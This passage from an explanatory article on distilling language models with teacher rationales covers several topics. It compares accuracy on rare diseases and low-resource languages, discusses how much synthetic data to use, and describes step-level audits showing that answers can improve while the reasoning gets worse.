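The phrase explains only part of the drop from 20.5 to 2.7 percent. The teacher and the filtered student also did poorly on those 604 cases, so the cases were harder to begin with. The difference between the two students, about 8 points, is a better estimate of the damage. Compared with the raw student, the filtered student diagnosed about 48 more patients correctly in this group, 20 fewer in the group where the raw student had guessed correctly, and 19 more in the rest, for a net gain of 47 out of 2,000. Filtering didn't necessarily cause the loss of 20, because the researchers selected that group by the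 raw student's successes.

### Accuracy by number of training cases

Singh and colleagues also divided the test diseases into four groups by how many training cases each had. The last two columns give differences in percentage points.

| Median training cases per disease | Teacher | Raw student | Filtered student | Filtered student's lead over teacher | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
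| 7 | 14.8% | 10.4% | 13.3% | −1.6 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 13.7% | 11.5% | 13.9% | +0.2 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 15.9% | 18.5% | 21.4% | +5.5 | 2.9 |
| 59 | 17.7% | 28.6% | 29.8% | +12.1 | 1.2 |

The filtered student's overall lead comes from the diseases with many cases. For diseases with about seven cases, the student was no better than the teacher. A test set with more of the rarest diseases would have reduced or reversed the average lead.

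Filtering raised scores by a similar number of points in the first three groups and by less in the last. Relative to the raw student's score, the gain falls from 28 percent in the rarest group to 4 percent in the most common one. This would fit the idea that a student relies more on copied wording when it has little knowledge of a disease. But each group has only about 500 cases and the intervals are wide, so the difference between 2.9 and 1.2 points may be due to chance.

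The table does not establish that more cases per disease produce better diagnoses, because the researchers never varied the amount of data for a given disease. The teacher's accuracy had no significant relation to the number of cases, which counts against the explanation that the frequent diseases were simply easier. But to establish the effect of amount, the researchers would have had to train one student on 7 cases of a disease and another on 59 cases of the same disease.

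The flat result for the teacher also limits what we can learn from the study about teacher errors. If teachers know less about rarer subjects, as other evidence suggests, the number of cases in ZebraMap was a poor measure of rarity. Every test disease had at least nine cases in the collection, eight for the test and one for training, so disorders with very few known patients may be missing from the test.

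The researchers trained each student only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would change with another random seed. They also did not train a student on the diagnoses alone, so the gain over the untrained model could come largely from the correct answers rather than the rationales. The filtered student's lead over the teacher also depended on the scoring rule, shrinking from 4.0 to 2.2 points when the researchers accepted looser matches between disease names.

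The filtered student's responses also sounded too certain. They averaged 2.1 expressions of uncertainty each, about half the teacher's 4.1, although the student was wrong in four out of five cases.

Singh and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which beat all of these models. They used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words, to find the training case most similar to each test case, and gave that case's diagnosis as the answer. The answer was correct 39.4 percent of the time, about twice as often as the best student's. Some of this advantage may be artificial, because cases of one disease share distinctive terms such as gene names, and cases from the same article may have ended up in both training and test data. Even so, a hospital with these 18,388 cases would have got more correct diagnoses by searching them than by using a distilled model.

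### Gains and losses across 54 languages

Low-resource languages provide a broader test, because researchers can apply the same method to many of them. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline whose only input is the name of a language. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, generates prompts in that language, answers them with rationales, and translates a set of English instructions. The student is IBM's Granite 4 Micro, with about 3 billion parameters. Data and training together cost less than $50 per language.

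For 14 of the languages, Devine and colleagues trained students on two amounts of the same mixture. The small sets averaged 6.5 million tokens, and the full sets had 23 to 77 million. The translation scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Small sets | Full sets |
|---|---|---|---|
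| Reading comprehension | 41.8 | 41.7 | 48.8 |
| Exam questions | 33.7 | 33.5 | 35.3 |
| Topic classification | 66.5 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| Translation into English | 37.6 | 38.3 | 44.9 |
| Translation from English | 20.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 |

The small sets produced almost no improvement and made translation from English slightly worse, while the full sets improved every average. A developer who had tried only the small sets would probably have abandoned the project. Devine and colleagues conclude that the best amount is still an open question. They tested no sizes between the small and full sets, and none larger than the full sets.

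The averages also hide large differences between languages. The following scores are for the full sets.

| Language | From English, before and after | Into English, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 15.3 → 44.7 | 42.3 → 55.8 |
| Sindhi | 7.0 → 33.3 | 41.0 → 53.1 |
| Swahili | 20.1 → 38.8 | 41.0 → 52.8 |
| Telugu | 40.2 → 40.3 | 54.9 → 54.2 |
| Bengali | 37.4 → 36.5 | 53.5 → 51.1 |
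| Najdi Arabic | 42.9 → 35.6 | 58.7 → 57.4 |
| South Azerbaijani | 17.3 → 11.4 | 32.2 → 34.7 |
| Mizo | 12.5 → 5.2 | 27.8 → 28.4 |
| Chuvash | 7.2 → 3.1 | 26.6 → 23.8 |

Translation from English got worse in 6 of the 54 languages. The student was already fairly good at Bengali, so it had less to learn. Devine and colleagues found that languages with higher starting scores tended to gain less on four of the five tasks.

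That can't explain Chuvash or Mizo, where the student started near the bottom and still declined. A likely reason is that the teacher writes these languages badly. In Hämmerl and colleagues' study, a different system's translations into Chuvash needed heavy correction. Devine and colleagues checked informally that their teacher could write coherent text in the target languages, but they report no scores, so the explanation remains a guess. In Najdi Arabic, the teacher may have written standard Arabic instead of the regional variety.

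Reading tests alone would have made the training look successful in Mizo. The student's topic classification score rose from 65.7 to 69.7 percent and its translation into English improved slightly, but its score for writing Mizo fell by more than half. None of the benchmarks covered local knowledge, such as customs or law, where the teacher's errors are probably more frequent.

The amount of reasoning in the data mattered less than the amount of text in the target language. Rationales brought no consistent benefit when they replaced other text within a fixed number of tokens, but helped a little when added to that text. A developer with a limited training budget might therefore prioritize text in the target language and add rationales afterwards.

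In 2023, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to check summaries on 100,000 synthetic examples in English, and it improved in 32 of 45 test languages. When they split the same number of examples evenly among English, French, Spanish and German, it improved in 35. They expected that adding smaller languages would widen coverage but make the teacher's labels worse, and they left finding the best number of languages to future work. The results for Chuvash and Mizo suggest that a developer should decide separately for each language whether to add synthetic data.

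### Varying the amount for endangered languages

Devine and colleagues warn that their pipeline can't work for a language in which the teacher model has no ability at all, such as Kalamang, an endangered language of Indonesia. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) studied Kalamang, Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, and Mandan, a Native American language. They took facts about each language from a published grammar book instead of relying on the teacher for them.

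Their pipeline starts with 400 real sentences and their English translations. To make a new sentence, it replaces one word with another from a dictionary, and a language model adjusts the result to fit grammar rules from the book. Making 5, 10, 15 or 20 new versions of each sentence produces training sets of about 1,900 to 7,660 sentences. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on each set and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the 750 to 900 real sentences in the book.

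The effect of amount was different in every language:

- In Kalamang, the synthetic sets beat the real sentences on average at every size, by 3.6 points at 10 replacements and 3.5 at 20.
- In Tuatschin, the smallest sets scored 7.1 points below the real sentences, but the sets with 15 replacements scored 2.2 points above them.
- In Mandan, the synthetic sets did worse on average at every size. The deficit was smallest at 15 replacements, 0.8 points, and grew to 3.7 at 20.

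With the largest amount of synthetic data, the Mandan model began to write grammatical annotations instead of translations. Like the "ground truth" phrase, these annotations came from the process that produced the data, and the model had learned them as part of the task. The synthetic sentences also combined incompatible pieces, such as a verb stem that takes no object with an ending that requires one. Adding more sentences produced the same way trained the model further on these errors.

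The researchers trained for three passes over each set, so the larger sets also meant longer training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. The experiment used translations without rationales. Each language had only one grammar book, so a difference between languages may be a difference between books.

| Method (translation into English) | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
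|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-book sections in the prompt, no training | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, mean of 32 versions | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, best of 32 versions | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

The model translated Kalamang best when it had the grammar book to read as it worked. For the other two languages, a few hundred real sentences worked better than a typical synthetic set several times larger. The best synthetic versions scored higher still, but with 32 attempts, some of that lead is luck. A developer who wanted to rely on the best version would have to test it again on new sentences.

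### Where gains usually level off

In better-resourced settings, the first batch of synthetic data tends to bring most of the benefit. *Less is More* (2026) adapted a text-search model to Armenian with machine-translated Reddit posts. Ten thousand pairs of texts raised the model's average score from 64.3 to 76.1. Using a million pairs instead changed the result by less than one point in most cases and sometimes lowered it. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) also found diminishing gains beyond 10,000 examples per language.

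Returns from adding synthetic data also diminish at a much larger scale. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a pool of 10 billion synthetic Punjabi tokens raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 66.7 to 78.2 percent, and a pool of 30 billion raised it only to 79.8 percent.

No single amount of synthetic data suits every task. In *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Kaddour and Liu (2023) added different amounts of synthetic data to 1 percent of the original training set for two tasks. The student's score stopped rising after about 700 synthetic examples when the task was to turn database entries into sentences, but it was still rising at almost 50,000 when the task was to continue customer-service dialogues.

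Very small amounts of synthetic data can be enough when the student only has to choose a category. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), small models trained on as few as 50 synthetic examples classified texts more accurately than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had written the examples. Low-resource languages benefited most. A language model can evidently write a usable angry review even in a language where it often misjudges whether reviews are angry. This is a counterexample to the idea that a weak teacher always makes a weak student, but it concerns broad categories, not rare facts.

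Most of these curves show average scores. An average can level off because scores have stopped improving on all items, or because common items are still getting better while rare ones get worse. Distinguishing the two requires separate scores for common and rare items.

### A procedure for choosing the amount

A developer can find a reasonable amount of synthetic data by training the student on datasets of several sizes and checking its performance on the rare items. This is affordable for small models. At the prices Devine and colleagues give, one training run costs about $1 to $7, so three runs at each of five sizes would cost roughly $100 at most.

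Before training, the developer scores the untrained student, the teacher and a simple search method on the gold questions, separately for common and rare items. The search method should use the same cases or documents that the developer would otherwise turn into rationales. If search is clearly better than the teacher on rare items, as it was on ZebraMap, those cases or documents may be more useful in a search index or in the student's prompt than as training data.

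Each training set should contain all of the next smaller one and have the same share of rare subjects. Making each set four times as large as the last covers a wide range with few runs. It also helps to train one extra student on a small set for as many steps as the largest set requires, because if that student's performance also declines, the cause is long training rather than the additional rationales.

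The invented results below show why the separate scores matter. The test contains nine common items for every rare one.

| Rationales | Common items | Rare items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 18% | 38.7% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 17% | 44.0% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 24% | 52.8% |
| 16,000 | 61% | 22% | 57.1% |
| 64,000 | 63% | 14% | 58.1% |

The student trained on the largest set has the best overall score, but it does worse on rare items than it did before training. If the project is meant for rare items, the developer should stop at 4,000, or at 16,000 if the 2-point drop is within the margin of error.

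The slight dip at 1,000 is no reason to stop adding data, because small sets also failed in Tuatschin and in the 14 Kakugo languages before larger ones succeeded. A decline is a stronger reason to stop when it follows a gain and continues at the next size.

To judge whether a drop is real, the developer compares the two students question by question. If $b$ questions were right before and wrong now, $c$ were wrong before and right now, and there are $n$ questions in total, the 95 percent margin of error on the change is about

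$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If 30 of 200 rare-domain questions go from right to wrong and 18 go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 6 points. The margin of error is 6.8 points, so the drop could be chance. That margin covers only the variation from the choice of questions, and measuring the variation between students requires repeated training runs.

The questions should cover many different rare subjects. In Singh and colleagues' test, answers about the same disease tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.17 to 0.20. Their 2,000 cases were only as informative as about 830 to 910 cases that each involved a different disease, by the formula for clustered samples in the previous section.

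When scores on rare items fall but scores on common ones keep improving, the developer can choose a separate amount of data for each. To find the cause of the decline, the developer can train another student on all the common rationales but only as many rare ones as the best smaller set contained. If its rare score recovers, the additional rare rationales caused the decline, and the developer can leave them out or replace them with rationales written from documents. If the score doesn't recover, the amount of common material may be causing the student to lose rare knowledge, and adding more checked rare examples would be a better remedy.

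The last comparison is between synthetic data and examples written by experts. By the two-label formula, 100 correct examples are worth as much as 10,000 with a 45 percent random error rate. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, found that the best synthetic data fell short of human-labelled data by 3.1 percent in German and by 11.5 percent in Welsh, a smaller language. The developer should therefore train one student on the expert examples alone and another on the same examples plus the chosen synthetic set. If the second student does no better on rare items, the synthetic data hasn't helped with them.

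Expert examples can also improve the teacher. Kaddour and Liu fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter teacher on 125 real examples of judging whether one text follows from another. A student trained on those examples alone scored 60.7 percent. Adding examples that the teacher invented raised the score to 66.8 percent, and instead adding real texts that the teacher labelled raised it to 83.2 percent. Developers in a rare domain may therefore get more from a specialist's time if they fine-tune the teacher on the specialist's examples and have it label real case descriptions instead of inventing them.

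After choosing how much synthetic data to add, the developer needs to test the student on gold questions that weren't used to make the choice. The student's score on the questions that were used tends to overstate its performance, because the developer picked the amount that scored best on them.

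## Auditing the trained student

A score on held-out gold questions measures how often the student reaches the right answer, but not whether the reasoning before the answer is true. Distillation can improve the answers while making the reasoning worse. This matters most where people read the reasoning. A doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis will want to know why the model ruled out the alternatives, and a developer may want to use the student's rationales to train the next model.

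### A step-level audit in medicine

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues used a fairly standard method. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher, write two rationales for each of 10,178 training questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They withheld the correct answer from the teacher and kept only rationales that reached it. If the teacher got a question wrong five times in a row, they showed it the correct answer, which produced 870 of the 20,356 rationales. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the full set and compared it with the original model on 1,273 test questions.

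| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Step-error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. A developer who looked only at the first three rows would call the training a clear success.

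For the last row, the researchers took one sampled rationale per question, split it at its numbering or paragraph breaks, and showed each step separately to a judge, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question and the gold answer. They instructed the judge to ignore tone and confidence and label the facts correct, wrong or uncertain. The step-error rate excludes uncertain steps. For the teacher's own rationales on the same questions, the rate was 17.3 percent.

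By the judge's counts, the average rationale went from 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones to 3.2 of each, so the student lost more correct steps than it gained wrong ones. The share of wrong steps rose by 16.1 points (95 percent interval 14.5 to 17.7) when averaged by question so that long rationales don't count for more.

On one test question, both versions of the student choose the gold option and explain why another option is wrong. The untrained version's explanation is correct, but the trained version mistakes an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it. Both responses receive the same accuracy score.

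Two clinicians also labelled 450 steps, 150 each from the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher, without knowing where a step came from or how the judge had labelled it. The student's error rate rose with training from 22.8 to 35.8 percent by one clinician's labels and from 23.7 to 36.6 percent by the other's. The teacher's rates were 4.4 and 8.3 percent, respectively. With a simple random sample of this size, the 13-point increase would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the second clinician's labels don't narrow it much because both clinicians read the same steps. The result is convincing mainly because the judge's thousands of labels also show an increase.

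### What the controls rule out

The extra errors also appear in rationales that reach the correct answer. On the 784 questions where both versions reached the gold answer in the rationale that the judge examined, the step-error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent, or by 12.1 points when averaged by question. Keeping only the trained student's correct answers would therefore still leave errors in the rationales.

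Answer-conditioned rationales explain part of the rise. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without them and tested it on 500 questions, the rise was 11.8 points instead of 16.0. These rationales made up about 4 percent of the training data but seem to have caused about a quarter of the rise. However, the researchers trained each student only once, so some of the 4.2-point difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

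One control used a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. The student trained on its rationales improved less, to 78.8 percent by majority vote, but the student's step-error rate rose only to 41.1 percent. If the student had mainly been copying false statements, the weaker teacher should have raised the error rate more, because its reasoning was probably less accurate. In a separate test on 500 questions, the judge found errors in 31.5 percent of Qwen3-14B's steps. Most of the trained student's errors therefore seem to originate with the student. Qwen3-14B may have raised the error rate less because it belongs to the same model family as the student and its writing is more similar to the student's.

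The trained student writes smoother prose with fewer numbered lists, which might have influenced the judge. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite the untrained student's steps as prose and the trained student's steps as numbered outlines. The gap was still 18.6 points. It was 13.4 points when they split both texts into chunks of sentences, and 14.2 when they hid the gold answer from the judge.

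They also repeated the experiment with other students, testing each on 500 questions with one rationale per question.

| Student | Accuracy, before → after | Step-error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

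The step-error rate rose less in larger students. Averaged by question, it rose 3.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The original student's step-error rate also rose on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, from 32.2 to 49.5 percent, with no gain in accuracy.

### How answers can improve while reasoning gets worse

Jiang and colleagues explain the student's better answers by what it could already do before training. For each question, they ranked the options by how often the untrained student chose them in 64 samples. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 improvements, the gold option had already ranked second. Training corrected the majority vote on only seven of the 48 questions for which the untrained student never sampled the gold option.

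Suppose 30 of 64 samples choose one wrong option and 28 choose the right one. If training moves two samples from the wrong option to the right one, the share of correct samples for that question rises by only 3 points, but the majority vote changes from wrong to right. This is why majority-vote accuracy rose by over 9 points, although the average share of correct samples rose by less than 5.

A student can get better at choosing among four options without learning much that is new. A rationale contains many separate claims about symptoms, mechanisms and competing diagnoses, and comparing the student's answer with the gold option checks hardly any of them. According to the researchers, the student learned to write like an expert without learning the facts an expert would use. This fits the evidence from earlier experiments that students pick up the form of a rationale more easily than new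 facts. The step-error rate also rose by 14 to 23 points at every rank, so the problem wasn't confined to questions the student had just learned to answer.

Another possible explanation is that the trained student picks an answer first and then makes up reasons for it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by stopping each rationale after every step and measuring the probability the student gave to its eventual answer. The trained student was less committed at the start, with an average probability of 0.64 before the first step, compared with 0.75 for the untrained student. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about two other distilled models with 8 billion parameters, whose long rationales looked more like explanations added after the fact. However, the two studies used different tests and models. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't found the full cause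 of the extra errors.

After training, the student's reasoning was much less accurate, but it used words such as "may" or "likely" about as often as before, so readers could not detect the drop from how often it hedged. Steps with such words were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, both before and after training.

### Where the effect stops

On ARC-Challenge, the school science questions, a separately trained student's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.6 percent, and its step-error rate barely changed, from 9.2 to 8.6 percent. The untrained student already answered most of the questions correctly, and the explanations were short and closely tied to the answers. On grade-school maths, the step-error rate rose from 6.7 to 11.3 percent. The teacher's steps there were worse than the untrained student's, so copying the teacher could explain some of the increase.

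Mistral-7B is the more important exception, because it improved on both measures with the same medical training data. It started with so many wrong answers and false steps that the teacher's rationales apparently taught it things it needed. Its accuracy clearly improved, but its reasoning may not have, because the judge marked 14.9 percent of its steps as uncertain after training, against 0.1 percent before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate would be 56.7 percent, almost the same as before training.

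### How far to trust the result

The absolute error rates depend heavily on the judge. Under the same instructions, the rate rose from 9.7 to 17.3 percent with GLM-4-32B as the judge and from 18.2 to 26.0 percent with Hunyuan-A13B, but both left more than half of the steps unlabeled. Kimi-K2.6 marked more errors than the clinicians did in the text of all three models, so the 50 percent figure is probably too high. The rate rose with every judge, so the increase is a safer conclusion than any of the absolute rates.

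The judge also flagged a step if any claim in it was false, so steps with more claims would be flagged more often even if each claim were as reliable as before. If errors are independent, the trained student's steps would need about 1.9 times as many claims to explain the whole rise. That is unlikely, since the gap was still 17.4 points between steps of similar length, but steps with more claims for their length could explain some of the rise.

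The experiment also lacks a student trained on answers alone or on its own rationales, so it can't separate the damage caused by the teacher's text from the damage caused by fine-tuning in general.

Nobody appears to have repeated the medical audit, but a similar study in another field includes the bare-answer comparison. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student to answer questions about scientific papers. They split its responses into single claims and checked whether the source paper supported each one.

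| Training | Accuracy | Claims that the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 69.8% |
| Bare answers | 50.2% | 67.5% |
| Rationales that passed an answer filter | 51.4% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 57.0% |

Whenever accuracy rose, the share of claims supported by the paper fell. Training on bare answers caused some of this drop, so fine-tuning itself seems to contribute, and training on rationales added to it. Experts who didn't know which model had written a claim also found less support after on-policy distillation, with unsupported claims rising from 28.5 to 38.3 percent. This measure differs from the one in the medical audit, because a claim can be true without appearing in the paper.

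*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used rationales in a fixed form that a program could check, so it didn't need judges. Each rationale named the type of question and the relevant fact in a passage. Correct rationales led to correct answers on only 28 percent of test problems, and students trained on wrong rationales with correct answers weren't reliably less accurate. One question asked where a man worked while he also worked for Haigazian University. The student's rationale cited his job at a Royal Air Force college, but the student correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia.

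Other medical studies are more favourable to fine-tuning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that it gave the highest medical knowledge score of the training methods compared, though each step contributed less towards the answer. One of the models was a base model, which may have had more to gain, as Mistral-7B did. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) reports that students trained on reasoning from clinicians' published case reports gave more correct diagnoses and mentioned more of the clinicians' reasons, though the latter measure doesn't count false statements the students added. The students that Zhang and colleagues trained on rule-checked steps also improved in both answers and reasoning. Distillation therefore doesn't always worsen reasoning, although training on unchecked rationales carries that risk.

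### What follows for rarer domains

A short answer about a rare disease or local law leaves most of the reasoning unchecked, as in the medical exam, so better accuracy in these fields is no evidence of better reasoning.

Auditors can't assume that the damage will be larger in an under-represented domain, or that there will be any. Textbooks and websites explain nearly all of exam medicine many times over, so it isn't under-represented, and Jiang and colleagues didn't report results by how common a disease is. A student with less knowledge of a subject will probably invent more when it imitates expert writing. Before training, it might write only that ribose-5-phosphate isomerase is involved in sugar metabolism, which is vague but true, and afterwards it might confidently name the wrong pathway. But a student whose reasoning about a rare disorder is already mostly false has less accurate reasoning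 to lose, and it might improve, as Mistral-7B did, if the teacher has accurate information about the disorder.

The teacher in the medical audit also wrote fairly accurate steps. A teacher in a rare domain may not, in which case the student can learn the teacher's systematic errors and add fabrications of its own.

The damage is also harder to detect there. With the weak judge from the earlier rare-disease example, a rise in the true error rate from 40 to 60 percent would look like a rise from 18 to 22 percent unless the developer corrected for the judge's errors.

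### An audit in five steps

The developer should **test the student before distillation** as well as after, with the same prompt and token limit, and save the untrained student's rationales for the third step. Kajitsuka and colleagues added this comparison to earlier maths experiments, with students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that most of the students did worse after distillation.

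A test that takes less work can help a developer decide whether to distill at all. The developer gives the teacher and the student the same few worked examples and compares their accuracy. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers led students by more than 30 points, and distillation consistently helped on 10 or 11 of them. It did not consistently help on any of three tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points. The 30-point cutoff is a rule of thumb, and it predicts only whether the student's answers will improve.

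Rare items should be scored separately, because overall accuracy can hide poor results on them. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter student learned to predict the products of chemical reactions. In the last training stage, its accuracy rose by 3.9 points overall but fell by 20.0 points on oxidations. In the rare-disease test by Singh and colleagues, the student outperformed its teacher overall, but not on the diseases with the fewest training cases.

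**The developer can have a sample of steps judged blind.** The developer collects rationales for the same questions from the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher, and splits them into steps by the same rule. The steps are then mixed, stripped of anything that identifies their source, and rated one at a time by a judge. The intervals that Jiang and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 5 points with 100 questions and 4 points with 200. Samples of this size are enough to detect a rise like that of their 8-billion-parameter student, but barely enough to detect the smaller rises in their larger students. Rare items need a separate sample.

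Auditors should sample steps from the whole rationale. In the untrained student's text, the error rate was 8.9 percent in the first fifth of a rationale and 46.0 percent in the last, so a sample of opening steps would miss most of the errors. Running the judge both with and without the gold answer is also worthwhile. With the answer, the error rate for steps that proposed possible diagnoses rose from 31.1 to 61.8 percent after training. Without it, the rate rose only from 33.2 to 43.3 percent, which could be due to chance. A judge given the diagnosis may mark a reasonable suggestion as wrong only because it differs from the final answer.

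**Experts should label a subset of the steps.** The subset should include steps the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, especially on rare subjects. Two experts should independently label at least some of the same steps, to show how far specialists agree. They should also record how serious each error is. In the medical audit, the clinicians classed 48 of 53 and 54 of 56 errors in the trained student's steps as medically false or clinically critical.

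A script can search the student's output for leaked phrases, such as "ground truth", "the correct option is" or "according to the passage", and for final answers that appear unusually early. Someone should also read a few dozen rationales for wording that the script misses.

Two further tests show whether the student responds properly to evidence. The first changes the fact that decides a case, such as the laboratory result that separates a rare disease from a common one, and checks whether the answer changes. When Xu and colleagues edited papers this way, the untrained student kept its old answer in 20.1 percent of the cases it had originally got right, compared with 29.6 percent for the student trained on rationales. The second test tells the student that its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. Aneesh and colleagues' student then abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers and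 fixed only about 6 percent of its wrong ones.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Earlier choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is no better than before training | The student already knew what the rationales could teach, or training damaged it | Whether to distill at all, and for how long to train |
| Common items improve and rare ones get worse | The teacher repeats errors on rare subjects, or common data crowds them out | The teacher test, and the amount of data for each group |
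| Answers improve, steps get worse, and the teacher's steps are mostly true | The student copies the style without the facts | The size of the student, and whether it should write rationales at all |
| Answers improve, steps get worse, and the same errors appear in the teacher's steps | The student has learned the teacher's false statements | Step checks, and documents for the teacher |
| Leaked phrases or very early answers | The teacher saw the gold answer | The generation prompt, and the script that cleans the rationales |
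| The answer stays the same when the deciding fact changes | The student relies on what it already believed | The training questions, which should include pairs of cases that differ in one fact |

The problem in the third row is the hardest to fix, because removing the teacher's false statements won't help much if the student invents its own. Xu and colleagues got the best results by marking the deciding passage for the teacher during on-policy distillation. Accuracy rose to 60.6 percent and the share of supported claims to 76.0 percent, both higher than before training. If the developer can't do anything similar, they can train the student on bare answers and show users no reasoning, which keeps false explanations from users but also leaves them with no explanation to check.
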